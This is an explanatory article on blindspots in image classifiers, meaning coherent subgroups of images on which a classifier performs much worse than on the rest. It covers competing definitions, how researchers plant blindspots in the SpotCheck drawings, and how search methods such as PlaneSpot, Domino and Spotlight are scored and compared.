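# Blindspots in image classifiers: what it means to fail on a coherent subgroup of images

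## What a blindspot is, and how it differs from a weak class

A blindspot is a group of images that a person would recognise as one kind of thing, and on which an image classifier does much worse than on other images. A program that finds cats in photographs may do well with cats indoors but miss most cats in snow. A program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays may find them in patients who already have a chest drain but miss them in those who don't. Failures like these are easy to overlook because developers usually judge a classifier by its average score, which a small group of images hardly changes.

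### Classifiers and their scores

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list. ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers, has 1,000 classes, including "library", "hog" and "tench" (a freshwater fish). Some classifiers have only two classes, such as "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". Most classifiers also give each class a confidence between 0 and 1.

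Developers train a classifier on labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Then they try it on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of the training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of images in a single class that it correctly assigns to that class. If a test set holds 1,000 cats and the classifier labels 900 of them "cat", its recall on cats is 90%, regardless of how it labels the other images. When all the images belong to one class, recall and accuracy are the same number, so researchers who work on one class at a time use either word.

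### The two conditions

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define a blindspot as a coherent set of images on which a classifier performs significantly worse than on the rest of the data. In symbols, let f be the classifier, D the labelled images, Ψ (psi) some part of D, and p a score such as recall. Then Ψ is a blindspot if it is coherent and

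p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

where D∖Ψ stands for everything in D outside Ψ, and ≪ means "is much less than". "Coherent" means that a concept which people can understand unites the images. "Significantly" here just means "by a lot"; the formula involves no statistical test.

If a large gap in accuracy were enough to make a blindspot, the set of all images that the classifier got wrong would qualify. The classifier scores 0% on that set and 100% on everything else, so no other set could have a larger gap. But the set might contain a blurred dog, a teapot seen from above and a fish in a net, and the only description that fits them all is "the ones it got wrong". Nobody can apply that description to a new photograph without running the classifier first. Every imperfect classifier has such a set, so a developer learns nothing from its existence. In a study of methods for finding blindspots, *Where Does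 My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used small random samples of misclassified images as their baseline, because such samples have a high error rate and are unlikely to be coherent.

A coherent subgroup is a blindspot only if the classifier does noticeably worse on it. "Cats outdoors" is a subgroup, meaning a set of images that fit a description, and anyone could sort photographs by it. But if the classifier finds 89% of the cats outdoors and 90% of the other cats, the difference is too small to make "cats outdoors" a blindspot.

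The performance gap has to appear across all the images that fit a group's description, including the ones the classifier got right. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that gets 90% of photographs of zebras with people right. Someone who collects only the other 10% has a set that looks coherent and has a 100% error rate, and could easily conclude that the classifier fails on all photographs of zebras with people. Search methods are prone to return such sets because they are designed to look for high-error images.

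Unlike the gap, coherence has no formula, and papers differ a little on what counts as coherent. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a search method of the same name, requires a concept that would be familiar to an expert in the field, so a group of X-rays may be coherent to a radiologist but not to anyone else. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) accepts any attribute that is either visible or meaningful, such as patient demographics. This includes groups whose shared attribute is in the hospital record and may not show in the image. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a large percentage of the images share the concept. In experiments, researchers mostly avoid the difficulty by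 building the group from features that already have names (the number of features is the group's specificity). Johnson and colleagues tested a separate question, whether different people shown the same failures arrive at the same description.

### A sound class with a blindspot, and a weak class without one

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of cats, 900 of them indoors and 100 in snow. A classifier correctly labels 873 of the indoor cats (97%) but only 27 of the cats in snow, so its recall for the class is 90%. A developer who sees 90% for "cat" in a list of per-class scores will probably not investigate further. Yet cats in snow are an easily recognized group, and the classifier misses nearly three out of four of them.

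A different classifier might find 60% of cats overall and the same share of cats indoors, in snow, at night, and under any other description that anyone tries. This is a class error, meaning poor performance on the class as a whole. By ordinary measures it is a worse result than the 90%, but it contains no blindspot, because the failures are spread evenly and no description of the scene helps to predict them. The error is also easy to see, because the 60% appears in the per-class scores.

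A blindspot and a weak class call for different remedies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose software fails to detect stop signs in snow. A company that knows this can collect more pictures from snowy regions, or hold back the release there. If the company is mistaken and the software misses stop signs just as often in other conditions, this effort is misdirected and may even make the software worse on other groups.

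Class errors are fairly common in published results. *Deep Learning-Based Tooth Localization and Abnormality Detection on Panoramic Radiographs* (2026) reports on a system that marks teeth and signs of disease on wide X-rays of the whole jaw. The system is a detector, so it locates things in an image as well as naming them, but like a classifier it can be scored on each class separately. The paper uses F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of the system's reports that are correct) and run from 0 to 1. The system scored 0.904 on impacted teeth and 0.885 on caries (tooth decay), but 0.568 on periapical lesions (patches of disease around the tip of a root) and 0.585 on deep caries.

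The class's score reveals the weakness on periapical lesions without any special search, but it doesn't show whether the system is equally weak on all of them. The study describes disease detection as hardest for low-contrast lesions, which barely stand out from the surrounding bone. If the system found nearly all the high-contrast periapical lesions but hardly any of the low-contrast ones, the class would contain a blindspot as well as having a poor overall score. Checking this would require sorting the lesions by contrast and scoring the two groups separately.

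Whether the low score on deep caries is a class error or a blindspot depends on how the designers defined the classes. They made "caries" and "deep caries" two classes, so it is a class error. Had they used the same system and X-rays but a single class for all tooth decay, deep caries would have been a subgroup of that class, and a much lower score there would have been a blindspot, hidden by the better score on ordinary cases. (The gap might have been smaller than the one between 0.885 and 0.585, since confusing the two kinds of decay would no longer have counted as a mistake.)

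The mix of images in the test set matters in a similar way. The classifier that finds 97% of cats indoors and 27% of cats in snow would have a recall of only 41% in a place where 80% of cat photographs have snow in them. The blindspot that a good class score had hidden would now show up as a bad class score. A subgroup that was rare in the training data can become common in a new setting, which Metzen and colleagues give as a reason to look for failures on rare subgroups before releasing a classifier.

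### What to compare the subgroup with

Read literally, Plumb and colleagues' definition also covers a whole weak class. If a classifier gets 60% of dogs right and 94% of everything else, the set of all dogs satisfies both conditions, because "dogs" is a coherent concept. So does any coherent subset of dogs. "Dogs on sofas" would count as a blindspot even though the sofa doesn't affect accuracy, and so would "dogs on grass" and "brown dogs".

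Choosing the comparison images more carefully solves this problem. The table gives an example using an invented test set of 10,000 images: the 1,000 cats described above, 1,000 dogs that the classifier gets right 60% of the time under every condition, and 8,000 images of other things, which it gets right 95% of the time. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Subgroup | Score | Gap to all other images | Gap to its whole class | Gap to the rest of its class | Gap to faultless labelling |
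|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats in snow (100 images) | 27% | 65 | 63 | 70 | 73 |
| Dogs in snow (100 images) | 60% | 31 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All dogs (1,000 images) | 60% | 34 | 0 | nothing left to compare | 40 |

Cats in snow stand out under either comparison, but the dogs stand out only when compared with all other images. The general formulas of Plumb and colleagues and of Eyuboglu and colleagues make that comparison, and it gives both groups of dogs a gap of more than 30 points. Within the class, the gap is zero. Researchers who want to exclude errors that affect a whole class therefore compare images within that class. Plumb and colleagues do this in practice. Their search method takes the images of one class at a time, and the real blindspots they revisited from earlier papers each lie within a single class.

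Comparing within a class still leaves a choice. Johnson and colleagues subtract the subgroup's accuracy from the accuracy on the whole class, subgroup included:

gap = (accuracy on the class) − (accuracy on the subgroup).

Liu and colleagues compare images of a class that have some attribute with images of the same class that lack it, so the subgroup does not affect its own baseline. If the subgroup makes up a share s of the class, its gap to the whole class is (1 − s) times its gap to the rest of the class. For the cats in snow, s is 0.1, so a gap of 70 points to the rest of the class becomes 63 points to the whole class. The difference is much greater for a large subgroup. In the snowy place where s is 0.8, the gap to the rest of the class is still 70 points, but the gap to the whole class is only 14. By the rule of Johnson and colleagues, a failure that takes up most of a class will therefore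 hardly register as a blindspot. This is partly reasonable, because the class score has by then dropped to 41%, which already shows that there is a problem. But comparing the subgroup with the rest of the class is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the problem is.

Both comparisons somewhat understate a blindspot when the class has several, because each blindspot lowers the score against which the others are measured. If a further 100 of the 1,000 cats were photographs taken at night, also with 27% recall, the score for images outside the snow group would fall from 97% to 89%, and the gap for snow would fall from 70 points to 62. Plumb and colleagues found a similar case in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Earlier researchers had found that the class "baseball glove" had a blindspot for gloves without people. Among the gloves *with* people, which ought to be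 the easy ones, Plumb and colleagues found that the classifier also had low confidence on gloves away from a baseball field and on black-and-white pictures of teams.

Working within one class also has a drawback when a blindspot crosses labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a bird. Birds and open sky mostly occurred together in its training images, so it learned to associate sky with birds and now predicts "bird" for pictures of empty sky. Recall on the class "bird" does not count these errors, because the pictures contain no birds. Finding them requires comparing empty skies with other scenes in the class "no bird".

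The same habit probably also causes the opposite mistake, where the classifier misses birds that have no sky behind them. Eyuboglu and colleagues' general formula puts every image whose label disagrees with the misleading feature into one failing group. Here, that group would include both empty skies and birds without sky, even though their labels differ. In a worked example with chest X-rays, though, they keep the two kinds of error in separate groups. Separate groups seem to meet the requirement of coherence better, since "empty sky" and "bird without sky" are both easy to picture and their union is not. Someone who searches one class at a time can find either group, but will have to notice unaided that the two are related.

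### How large a gap

The sign ≪ does not come with a number, so anyone who wants to apply the definition must supply one. Eyuboglu and colleagues write the requirement as

(mean score inside the group) < (mean score outside it) − ε,

where the margin ε (epsilon) depends on the application. In their experiments the score is accuracy and ε is 10 points. Liu and colleagues, four years later, also require a gap of at least 10 points. Johnson and colleagues have a threshold τ (tau) in the same role and use 0.2, or 20 points, to illustrate it, though their formula would allow zero, at which point any shortfall at all would count. Plumb and colleagues required at least 20 points of recall in their experiments with photographs.

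Earlier work had found that a classifier trained on ImageNet relied on anglers' hands to recognise a tench, which suggested a blindspot for tench that nobody is holding. Plumb and colleagues suspected that this description was too broad, and used a web search to collect 40 new photographs each of tench in people's hands, in nets and under water. The classifier recognised all 40 of the tench in hands, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those under water. The drop was mainly in the underwater photographs, where accuracy was about 11 points lower than on the other 80. "Tench under water" therefore counts as a blindspot if the required margin is 10 points, but not if it is 20.

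The 11-point gap is also uncertain. A score of 35 out of 40 has a standard error of around 5 points, so another 40 photographs might well have put the gap at 6 or 16 points. None of the definitions sets a minimum group size, so read literally, they would count a single missed photograph as a group with 0% recall. In practice, a claim about a blindspot needs enough images that the gap would still appear in a fresh sample.

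A margin in percentage points can also miss large relative differences in error rates when a classifier is accurate overall. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and 10% of some subgroup, it errs ten times as often on the subgroup, but the gap is 9 points, so a margin of 10 doesn't count the subgroup as a blindspot. That is probably fine for sorting holiday photographs but may not be for screening for a dangerous disease, which is a good reason to choose ε for each application.

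### Errors that no classifier could avoid

Sometimes a classifier fails on a group of images because the images themselves are ambiguous. For example, 100 photographs taken at dusk, half of cats and half of foxes, might show the animal only as a dark shape that could be either. Nobody can do better than guess, so even the best possible classifier would get about half of them wrong. If a real classifier gets 55 wrong, then "animals at dusk" is a coherent group on which it does much worse than on clearer photographs, but training it differently would have helped little.

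Metzen and colleagues build this into the definition. For a subgroup z, they take the classifier's risk R_f(z), which is its average loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are), and subtract the baseline risk R_B(z), which is the loss that would remain even for a classifier that knew the true probability of each class given the image:

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z).

They rank subgroups by R(z), and those with a high enough value are the failures they are looking for. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the dusk photographs have a risk of 0.55 and a baseline of 0.50, which leaves 0.05. The cats in snow have a risk of 0.73. People easily recognise a cat in snow, so the baseline is close to zero and nearly all of the 0.73 remains.

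R(z) compares a classifier's performance on each subgroup only with the best achievable performance on that subgroup, not with its performance on other images. Yet in their introduction, Metzen and colleagues describe subgroups on which a classifier does considerably worse than on the data as a whole. The last column of the table shows the gap that R(z) measures, which is 40 points for the dogs. The formula therefore excludes ambiguous images and includes evenly weak classes, while a comparison within a class does the reverse. A cautious developer could reasonably require both criteria.

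Real collections of images contain many cases of this sort. Plumb and colleagues asked a colleague to pick an ImageNet class that nobody had studied for blindspots, and the choice was "library". They found two groups of photographs on which the classifier had low confidence. The first, a plausible blindspot, showed libraries from the outside, and confidence was low even when a sign identified the building as a library. The second showed a single bookshelf. "Bookcase" is also an ImageNet class, and a picture of one bookshelf could fairly carry either label, so Plumb and colleagues suggest that the problem there may lie in the labelling. The formula of Metzen and colleagues would exclude much of that error, while the plain definition would count it.

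By contrast, Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately include groups with unreliable labels as one of the common types of failing group. Their example is a set of sandwich photographs whose annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Finding such a group is useful for repairing a dataset, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know what the classifier has failed to learn.

Some errors are hard to classify as avoidable or unavoidable. Plumb and colleagues found that a classifier did poorly on images from COCO's "cup" class that showed cups in sports stadiums. The classifier may have learned to associate cups with dining tables, or the cups may have been too small. Software shrinks each photograph to a standard size before the classifier processes it, so a cup in a distant spectator's hand may end up as a few pixels. The error is then unavoidable if judged by the shrunken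 image, where hardly anyone could find the cup, but avoidable if judged by the original photograph, because the images could be shrunk less.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate R_B(z). Metzen and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiments they treat the baseline as zero. To keep ambiguous images out, they choose classes that do not overlap and descriptions under which every image should clearly belong to one class. This works for a short list of distinct classes, but it would be hard to do for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include both "library" and "bookcase".

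They also use the median loss over the subgroup instead of the mean. Their test images come from a text-to-image generator, and the median keeps the few images that don't show what the text asked for from dominating the result. But the median can stay low even when the classifier fails on almost half of the images. A classifier that is confidently right on 60% of a subgroup and confidently wrong on 40% has a median loss near zero, so the subgroup would not count as a blindspot, although on an otherwise easy class it would be far over a 20-point threshold. Cats in snow, with 73% missed, would still count.

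### Other names for the same thing

Researchers use terms inconsistently, especially "slice". Eyuboglu and colleagues define a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute, regardless of how well the classifier does on them, which makes it the same as a subgroup. Many authors, however, use "slice discovery" to mean the search for groups on which a classifier does badly. Johnson and colleagues also use "slice" for whatever a search method returns, which may be neither coherent nor a real weakness. "Candidate group" is a better term for such a set. Liu and colleagues use "error slice" to mean a coherent group on which the classifier consistently underperforms, which is the same as a blindspot.

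"Systematic error" can refer to a classifier's mistakes or to the subgroup of images where it makes them. Eyuboglu and colleagues use the term for the mistakes a classifier makes on a slice, while Metzen and colleagues use it for the subgroup itself. Plumb and colleagues write "systemic errors", with no apparent difference in meaning.

A spurious correlation is one possible cause of a blindspot. It is a link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not determine the label, such as the link between birds and sky. Eyuboglu and colleagues list two other causes, rarity in the training data (photographs taken at night, say) and labels that are wrong more often in one group than elsewhere. A group on which a classifier fails for no known reason is also a blindspot, because the definition does not depend on the cause.

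The term "hidden stratification" comes from medical imaging. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used it for the problem that arises when a class contains distinct subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a classifier does badly on some of them. It describes the class as a whole, while "blindspot" refers to the particular subgroup on which the classifier fails. Once the subgroups are labelled, the stratification is no longer hidden, but the classifier may do just as badly on them as before.

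## Squares and circles: a blindspot specified feature by feature

Nobody can list every description that fits a photograph. A picture of a cat in snow also shows a certain breed, time of day and camera angle, among other things, and a classifier might do badly on a group of images that share any of these. A developer who finds one blindspot therefore can't know how many others remain. SpotCheck, a framework for testing methods that search for blindspots, avoids this problem by using simple computer drawings that a short list of features describes completely. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues introduced it in a workshop paper, *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (2022), and Plumb and colleagues described it in full in the paper that formally defines a blindspot.

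In SpotCheck, a small standard image network called ResNet-18 classifies drawings by whether they contain a square. The researchers choose a group of drawings and train the network to fail on them. Then they check whether a search method finds the group.

### Images and blindspots as lists

Every SpotCheck drawing has a background layer and a layer for the square, and one to three further layers can hold a rectangle, a circle or a piece of text. Each layer has attributes with two possible values. The background is white or grey, and plain or speckled. An object is present or absent, normal or small, blue or orange, solid or striped. In any one dataset, only some attributes vary, and the rest keep a default value. For each attribute that varies, the program picks one of the two values at random, then draws the picture and records the chosen values as (layer, attribute, value) triplets.

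The simplest example in the paper has three features that vary: whether there is a square, whether there is a circle, and the circle's colour. Squares are always blue in this dataset, so the colour of the square doesn't count as a feature. A drawing of a blue square and an orange circle has the list

(square, presence, true), (circle, presence, true), (circle, colour, orange).

A blindspot is a list of the same kind, but usually a shorter one. The blindspot in this example is

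(square, presence, true), (circle, presence, true).

An image belongs to the blindspot exactly when every triplet in the blindspot's list B is also in the image's list L (B ⊆ L). A feature that B leaves out can take any value, so the drawing with the orange circle belongs, and so does one with a blue circle. A drawing of a square alone does not belong, because its list contains (circle, presence, false).

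The program picks a colour for the circle even when it leaves the circle out, so the list for a drawing without a circle may still contain (circle, colour, blue). Without a rule against it, "no circle, and the circle is blue" could be a blindspot. It would contain about half of the drawings without circles, and nobody could tell them from the other half by looking. Plumb and colleagues therefore require that any blindspot defined by an object's colour, size or texture also include the object's presence in its definition. This keeps the groups coherent, because a person can check every feature that defines a blindspot against the picture.

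### How quickly groups shrink

The specificity of a blindspot is the number of triplets in its list. If each feature has two equally likely values and the features are independent, every added triplet halves the group, so a blindspot with k features covers a share of

(1/2)^k

of all images. Two features cover 25%, five cover about 3%, and seven cover 0.8%.

If a square is one of the required features, a blindspot's share of the images that contain a square is twice its share of all images. A network that missed every square in the two-feature example would have a recall of 50% on squares, and its developer would notice immediately. If it failed only on a seven-feature group, it would still find 98.4% of the squares.

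Small groups are also hard to measure. To collect 40 drawings from a seven-feature group, a researcher would need about 5,100 drawings in total. The problem can be much worse with photographs, because most features appear in far fewer than half of them. If five independent features each appear in a fifth of photographs, only one photograph in 3,125 has all five. A test set of 50,000 would contain about 16.

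As the groups shrink, the number of possible descriptions grows. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) count 162 groups that can be described using one or two of nine two-valued features. Descriptions that use exactly five features would add another 4,032. With so many small groups, a few are bound to score badly by chance. Gannamaneni and colleagues kept to two features in their experiments.

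The drawings in SpotCheck's main experiments vary in at most eight two-valued features, so there are at most 256 kinds, few enough to examine them all. Plumb and colleagues report that their trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the chosen blindspots and close to 0% accurate inside them, which they take to rule out any other blindspots. With a 1% error rate, there could still be one unintended blindspot defined by seven features, but a larger one would have noticeably lowered the average accuracy.

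### When the same errors fit different descriptions

Even complete knowledge of a network's errors may not settle which blindspots it has. Plumb and colleagues give an example with two independent features, X and Y, each equal to 0 or 1, and a network that fails whenever X = 1 or Y = 1. To make this concrete, let X = 1 mean that the background is grey and Y = 1 that there is a circle. The network then succeeds on only one of the four kinds of drawing, and at least two pairs of descriptions fit its failures:

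| Background | Circle | Network | One pair of descriptions | Another pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Right | none | none |
| Grey | No | Wrong | "grey background" | "grey background, no circle" |
| Grey | Yes | Wrong | "grey background" | "circle" |
| White | Yes | Wrong | "white background, circle" | "circle" |

Both pairs cover the same drawings. A third possible pair is "grey background" and "circle", which overlap. Most people would probably prefer this pair because it is the shortest, but the errors give no reason to prefer it.

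For a developer who finds all the failing drawings, the choice of pair makes little difference, since the same new training images would fix the failures either way. It matters more to someone who finds only some of the failures, wants to count blindspots, or needs to score a search method. Suppose the researchers had in mind "grey background" and "white background, circle", and the method returned the other pair. Its group "grey background, no circle" contains only half of the grey drawings, and its group "circle" is split evenly between the two intended blindspots. Together, the method's groups cover exactly the drawings that fail, but a group-by-group comparison with the researchers' list would count neither blindspot as found.

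Photographs raise the same difficulty. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a network on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs annotated for 40 attributes. The network only had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it was wrong about 6% of the time. The seven worst groups the search returned all consisted of people in hats, each with a different second feature, such as being a woman, being young, having no beard or not smiling. According to the dataset's own annotations, the error rate was 69% for women in hats and 44% for people in hats who weren't bald. Those two figures imply that the network was wrong on about a third of the men in hats. So "people in hats" is a blindspot by any of the usual margins, and "women in hats" is a worse one inside it. The other five descriptions mostly cover the same photographs.

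One way to choose between descriptions is to ask what caused the errors. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a group coherent if the classifier is wrong on its members for the same reason. They estimate how much each training image affected the classifier's error on each test image, and group test images if the same training images affected the errors on them. If all the errors on grey backgrounds came from one set of bad training images, that would be a reason to treat "grey background" as a single blindspot.

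But errors with a shared cause do not always form a group that people would recognise. In a test on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found one group that consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that had contributed most to the errors all showed a clock hand, which the network apparently confused with a snake. This is useful to know, but few people would group snakes and clocks together without being told about the clock hands.

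Plumb and colleagues avoid ambiguity by restricting which blindspots a network may have. Any two blindspots must specify different values for at least two of the same features. With only X and Y, a network can have "white background, no circle" together with "grey background, circle", or "white background, circle" together with "grey background, no circle", but never three blindspots at once. Every drawing in one blindspot then differs in at least two features from every drawing in the other, so the same drawings can't be divided into blindspots in a different way.

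The restriction limits which blindspots the experiments can include. Two blindspots can differ in two features only if both have fairly long lists of features, and each further blindspot has to differ from all the earlier ones. To fit up to three into one network, Plumb and colleagues used datasets with six to eight varying features and blindspots defined by five to seven. The main experiments therefore include nothing as simple as "squares with circles". They also exclude overlapping blindspots, which real classifiers may well have. For example, a classifier that misses cats in snow and cats at night will presumably also miss cats in snow at night. Plumb and colleagues also point out that each blindspot added to a network resembles the earlier ones more closely than a randomly chosen one would.

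### Planting a blindspot

A planted blindspot is one that researchers create on purpose. In SpotCheck, they give the wrong label to every training image in a chosen group. For example, they label every drawing that has both a square and a circle "no square". The test images keep their correct labels. The network learns the false rule along with the true one, so it misclassifies the test images in that group.

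People are unlikely to mislabel every image of a natural subgroup by accident, so Plumb and colleagues also tried gentler ways to induce blindspots. They used 50 configurations, each consisting of a dataset, its intended blindspots and a network trained on it. When they mislabelled the whole group, the network learned the intended blindspots in all 50 configurations. When they flipped each label in the group with a probability of 50%, it learned them in 36, and at 30% in only 5. Leaving the group out of the training images never produced the intended blindspots.

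The results for partial mislabelling make sense if the network mostly learns the most common label for each kind of drawing. With 30% of the group mislabelled, most of its labels are still correct and agree with what the network learns from all the other squares. At 50%, the group's labels carry no information, which may disturb the network's answers but doesn't teach it to give a consistent wrong answer.

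The failure of the last method is more surprising, because rarity in the training data is a common explanation for blindspots. The method probably failed because a square looks the same whether or not there is a circle beside it, so a network that has learned to recognise squares elsewhere can also recognise them in the missing combination. A cat in snow may differ more from the cats in the training data, since snow changes the light and may hide the cat's legs.

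Missing combinations can do more harm when the label depends on a combination. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, trained a network to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. They coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, leaving few that were not. The network first predicts which digits are present, then computes the sum from those predictions. On pairs of ones that were not red, it identified both digits correctly but still gave the wrong sum. Its training images often had a one on the left or a one on the right, but seldom had both without the red colouring.

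This example also has a misleading link between the colour and the answer, which is a more realistic way to plant a blindspot than mislabelling. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect neckties in CelebA photographs, which they selected so that people with neckties usually wore glasses and people without neckties usually didn't. The network was right for 99.1% of all people without a necktie but for only about half of those who wore glasses, and this blindspot would appear even if every training label were correct.

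In their main study, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted groups using all three causes they had identified in earlier research. They made some groups rare, at 1% to 10% of their class. They linked others to the label with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8, and in the remaining groups they mislabelled 1% to 30% of the images. They kept only the networks that did worse on the chosen group. SpotCheck's networks usually learned no blindspot when the share of mislabelled images was near 30%.

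Blindspots planted by complete mislabelling are therefore more extreme than most natural ones. Accuracy on them is near zero, whereas a classifier that does badly on cats in snow will usually find some of them. Planted blindspots may also be more clearly represented inside the network. To give the opposite answer for squares with circles, the network has to encode whether there is a circle, even though circles are irrelevant to the real task. A classifier that misses cats in snow may just fail to detect the cat, without encoding the snow at all. If so, planted blindspots are easier than natural ones to find by examining the network's internal representations. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds differ.

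### Scoring a search

Since the researchers know the planted blindspots, they can compare them with the candidate groups that a search method returns. Plumb and colleagues use two measures, which resemble the precision and recall of a classifier but apply to groups of images. The blindspot precision of a candidate group C with respect to a true blindspot Ψ is the share of C that lies inside Ψ:

precision = |C ∩ Ψ| / |C|,

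where |C| is the number of images in C and ∩ picks out the images that two groups have in common. If the precision is at least 0.8, C belongs to Ψ.

If precision were the only measure, descriptions that are too narrow would score well. Suppose a classifier fails on all zebras, and the test set has 200 of them, 60 with people. A search that returns "zebras with people" has a precision of 100%, because every image it returns is a zebra. But someone looking at those images may conclude that the people are the problem. Plumb and colleagues noticed the same risk in some published results from Domino, the search method of Eyuboglu and colleagues. Domino had returned men wearing glasses when the planted group was people wearing glasses, and smiling women when it was smiling people, so a user could easily have inferred a gender bias that wasn't there.

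Blindspot recall guards against this. It is the share of Ψ that the candidate groups belonging to it cover between them:

recall = |(all candidates that belong to Ψ) ∩ Ψ| / |Ψ|.

"Zebras with people" has a recall of 30%. If the search also returns "zebras without people", the two groups together contain all 200 zebras and the recall rises to 100%. The measure allows groups to be combined because a person who saw both could combine them, which would be difficult for a program.

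The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots whose recall reaches a threshold, also 0.8 in the SpotCheck experiments. The false discovery rate is the share of candidate groups that belong to no true blindspot. Nobody can calculate it for an ordinary collection of photographs, because a candidate that matches no known blindspot might belong to a true blindspot that nobody has found yet.

Konforti and colleagues instead favor precision over recall. They prefer small, pure candidate groups, even if each covers only part of a planted blindspot, because a broad failing group may contain several distinct problems. That is reasonable for someone who wants to repair a classifier one problem at a time, but it does not protect against the mistake about zebras and people.

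### How the searches work

Most search methods first turn each image into a representation, the list of numbers by which a network encodes it. Similar images tend to get similar numbers in the last layer before the network's answer, so one can think of the images as points in a space where similar ones lie close together. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) uses this property in a search method called Spotlight. Next, the methods look for clusters of nearby points on which the classifier makes many errors. Finally, they rank the clusters, and a person inspects the images in the top ones and tries to say what they have in common.

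PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced along with SpotCheck, is a simple version of this. It takes the images of one class and compresses the classifier's representation of each image to two numbers, which place it on a flat map. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number, with a small weight, and divides the points into clusters. Then it ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 50 errors scores 25, so it ranks above a cluster of 20 images that are all misclassified, which scores 20. In 20 configurations that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, PlaneSpot found 57% of the blindspots without the confidence score and 95% with it.

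They then compared four methods on 100 other configurations with one to three blindspots each. Every method received only the test images with squares and could return at most ten candidate groups.

| Method | Source of the representation | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A separate network | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions | 0.64 | 0.07 |
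| Spotlight | The classifier itself | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier itself, compressed to two numbers | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Part of Domino's disadvantage came from using CLIP, which learned from web pictures that look little like drawings of squares. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own representation instead, its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80. This increase would also fit the suspicion that complete mislabelling leaves a clear trace inside the classifier that a separate network such as CLIP would lack.

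Wang and colleagues repeated the test with some of SpotCheck's features. Their method, InfEmbed, had a discovery rate of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but the difference is well within their reported margin of error. InfEmbed also returned more false candidates.

### What makes a blindspot hard to find

When a network had more blindspots, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Earlier tests had mostly used networks with a single planted blindspot, so they probably overstated the methods' performance.

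Every method except Spotlight was also worse at finding more specific blindspots, those defined by seven features rather than five. Plumb and colleagues can't fully separate this effect from group size, because more specific blindspots in SpotCheck are also rarer. Spotlight's results depended on the minimum size set for the regions it returns. Minimum sizes of 1% and 2% of the images gave the same discovery rate in tuning, 0.88, but performed very differently on blindspots of different specificity. This may be because a seven-feature blindspot that requires a square makes up about 1.6% of the images with squares, so a region of at least 2% has to include some images from outside the blindspot. There may be no single setting that suits all of a classifier's blindspots.

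The kind of feature also mattered. All the methods had more trouble with blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Such a group is coherent, since anyone can see where the square is, but images that differ only in position may lie close together in a representation. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own representation, were less sensitive to the kind of feature than Barlow and Domino were.

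In many of the failures, the search merged several blindspots into one candidate group. Plumb and colleagues checked which groups contained the images from the blindspots each method had missed. For PlaneSpot, on average 57% of these images were in groups that merged different blindspots, and another 42% were in groups with too many images from outside any blindspot. For the other three methods, between 33% and 39% were in merged groups.

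A merged group can have a very high error rate and still be incoherent. If it combines small orange squares on grey backgrounds with large striped squares next to text, a person inspecting it will see little more than a lot of squares that the network missed. The clustering step seems to be at fault rather than the representation. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten configurations where merging was worst. In eight of them, the blindspots were easy to tell apart by eye, but the clustering step had joined them. SpotCheck may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because its rule against ambiguity makes the blindspots of one network resemble each other.

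Later comparisons on other data have not reproduced this ranking. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and its own new method on 886 networks from Eyuboglu and colleagues' collection, with groups planted in photographs by rarity, correlation or partial mislabelling. It counted how many of each method's ten highest-ranked images came from the planted group. PlaneSpot came last for all three causes, with between 18% and 29%, while Domino reached between 36% and 53%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because counting only ten images gives PlaneSpot no credit for covering whole blindspots, and CLIP is better suited to photographs than to drawings. But the reversal does limit PlaneSpot's 0.88 to drawings with completely mislabelled groups.

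Spotlight did even worse when Konforti and colleagues tested it on four other datasets in 2026. By a similar count of ten images, it never scored above 25%, while Domino scored between 41% and 86%. They attribute this to Spotlight's search for high error, which does little to distinguish one kind of failure from another.

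## Zebras, and elephants with people: blindspots planted in photographs

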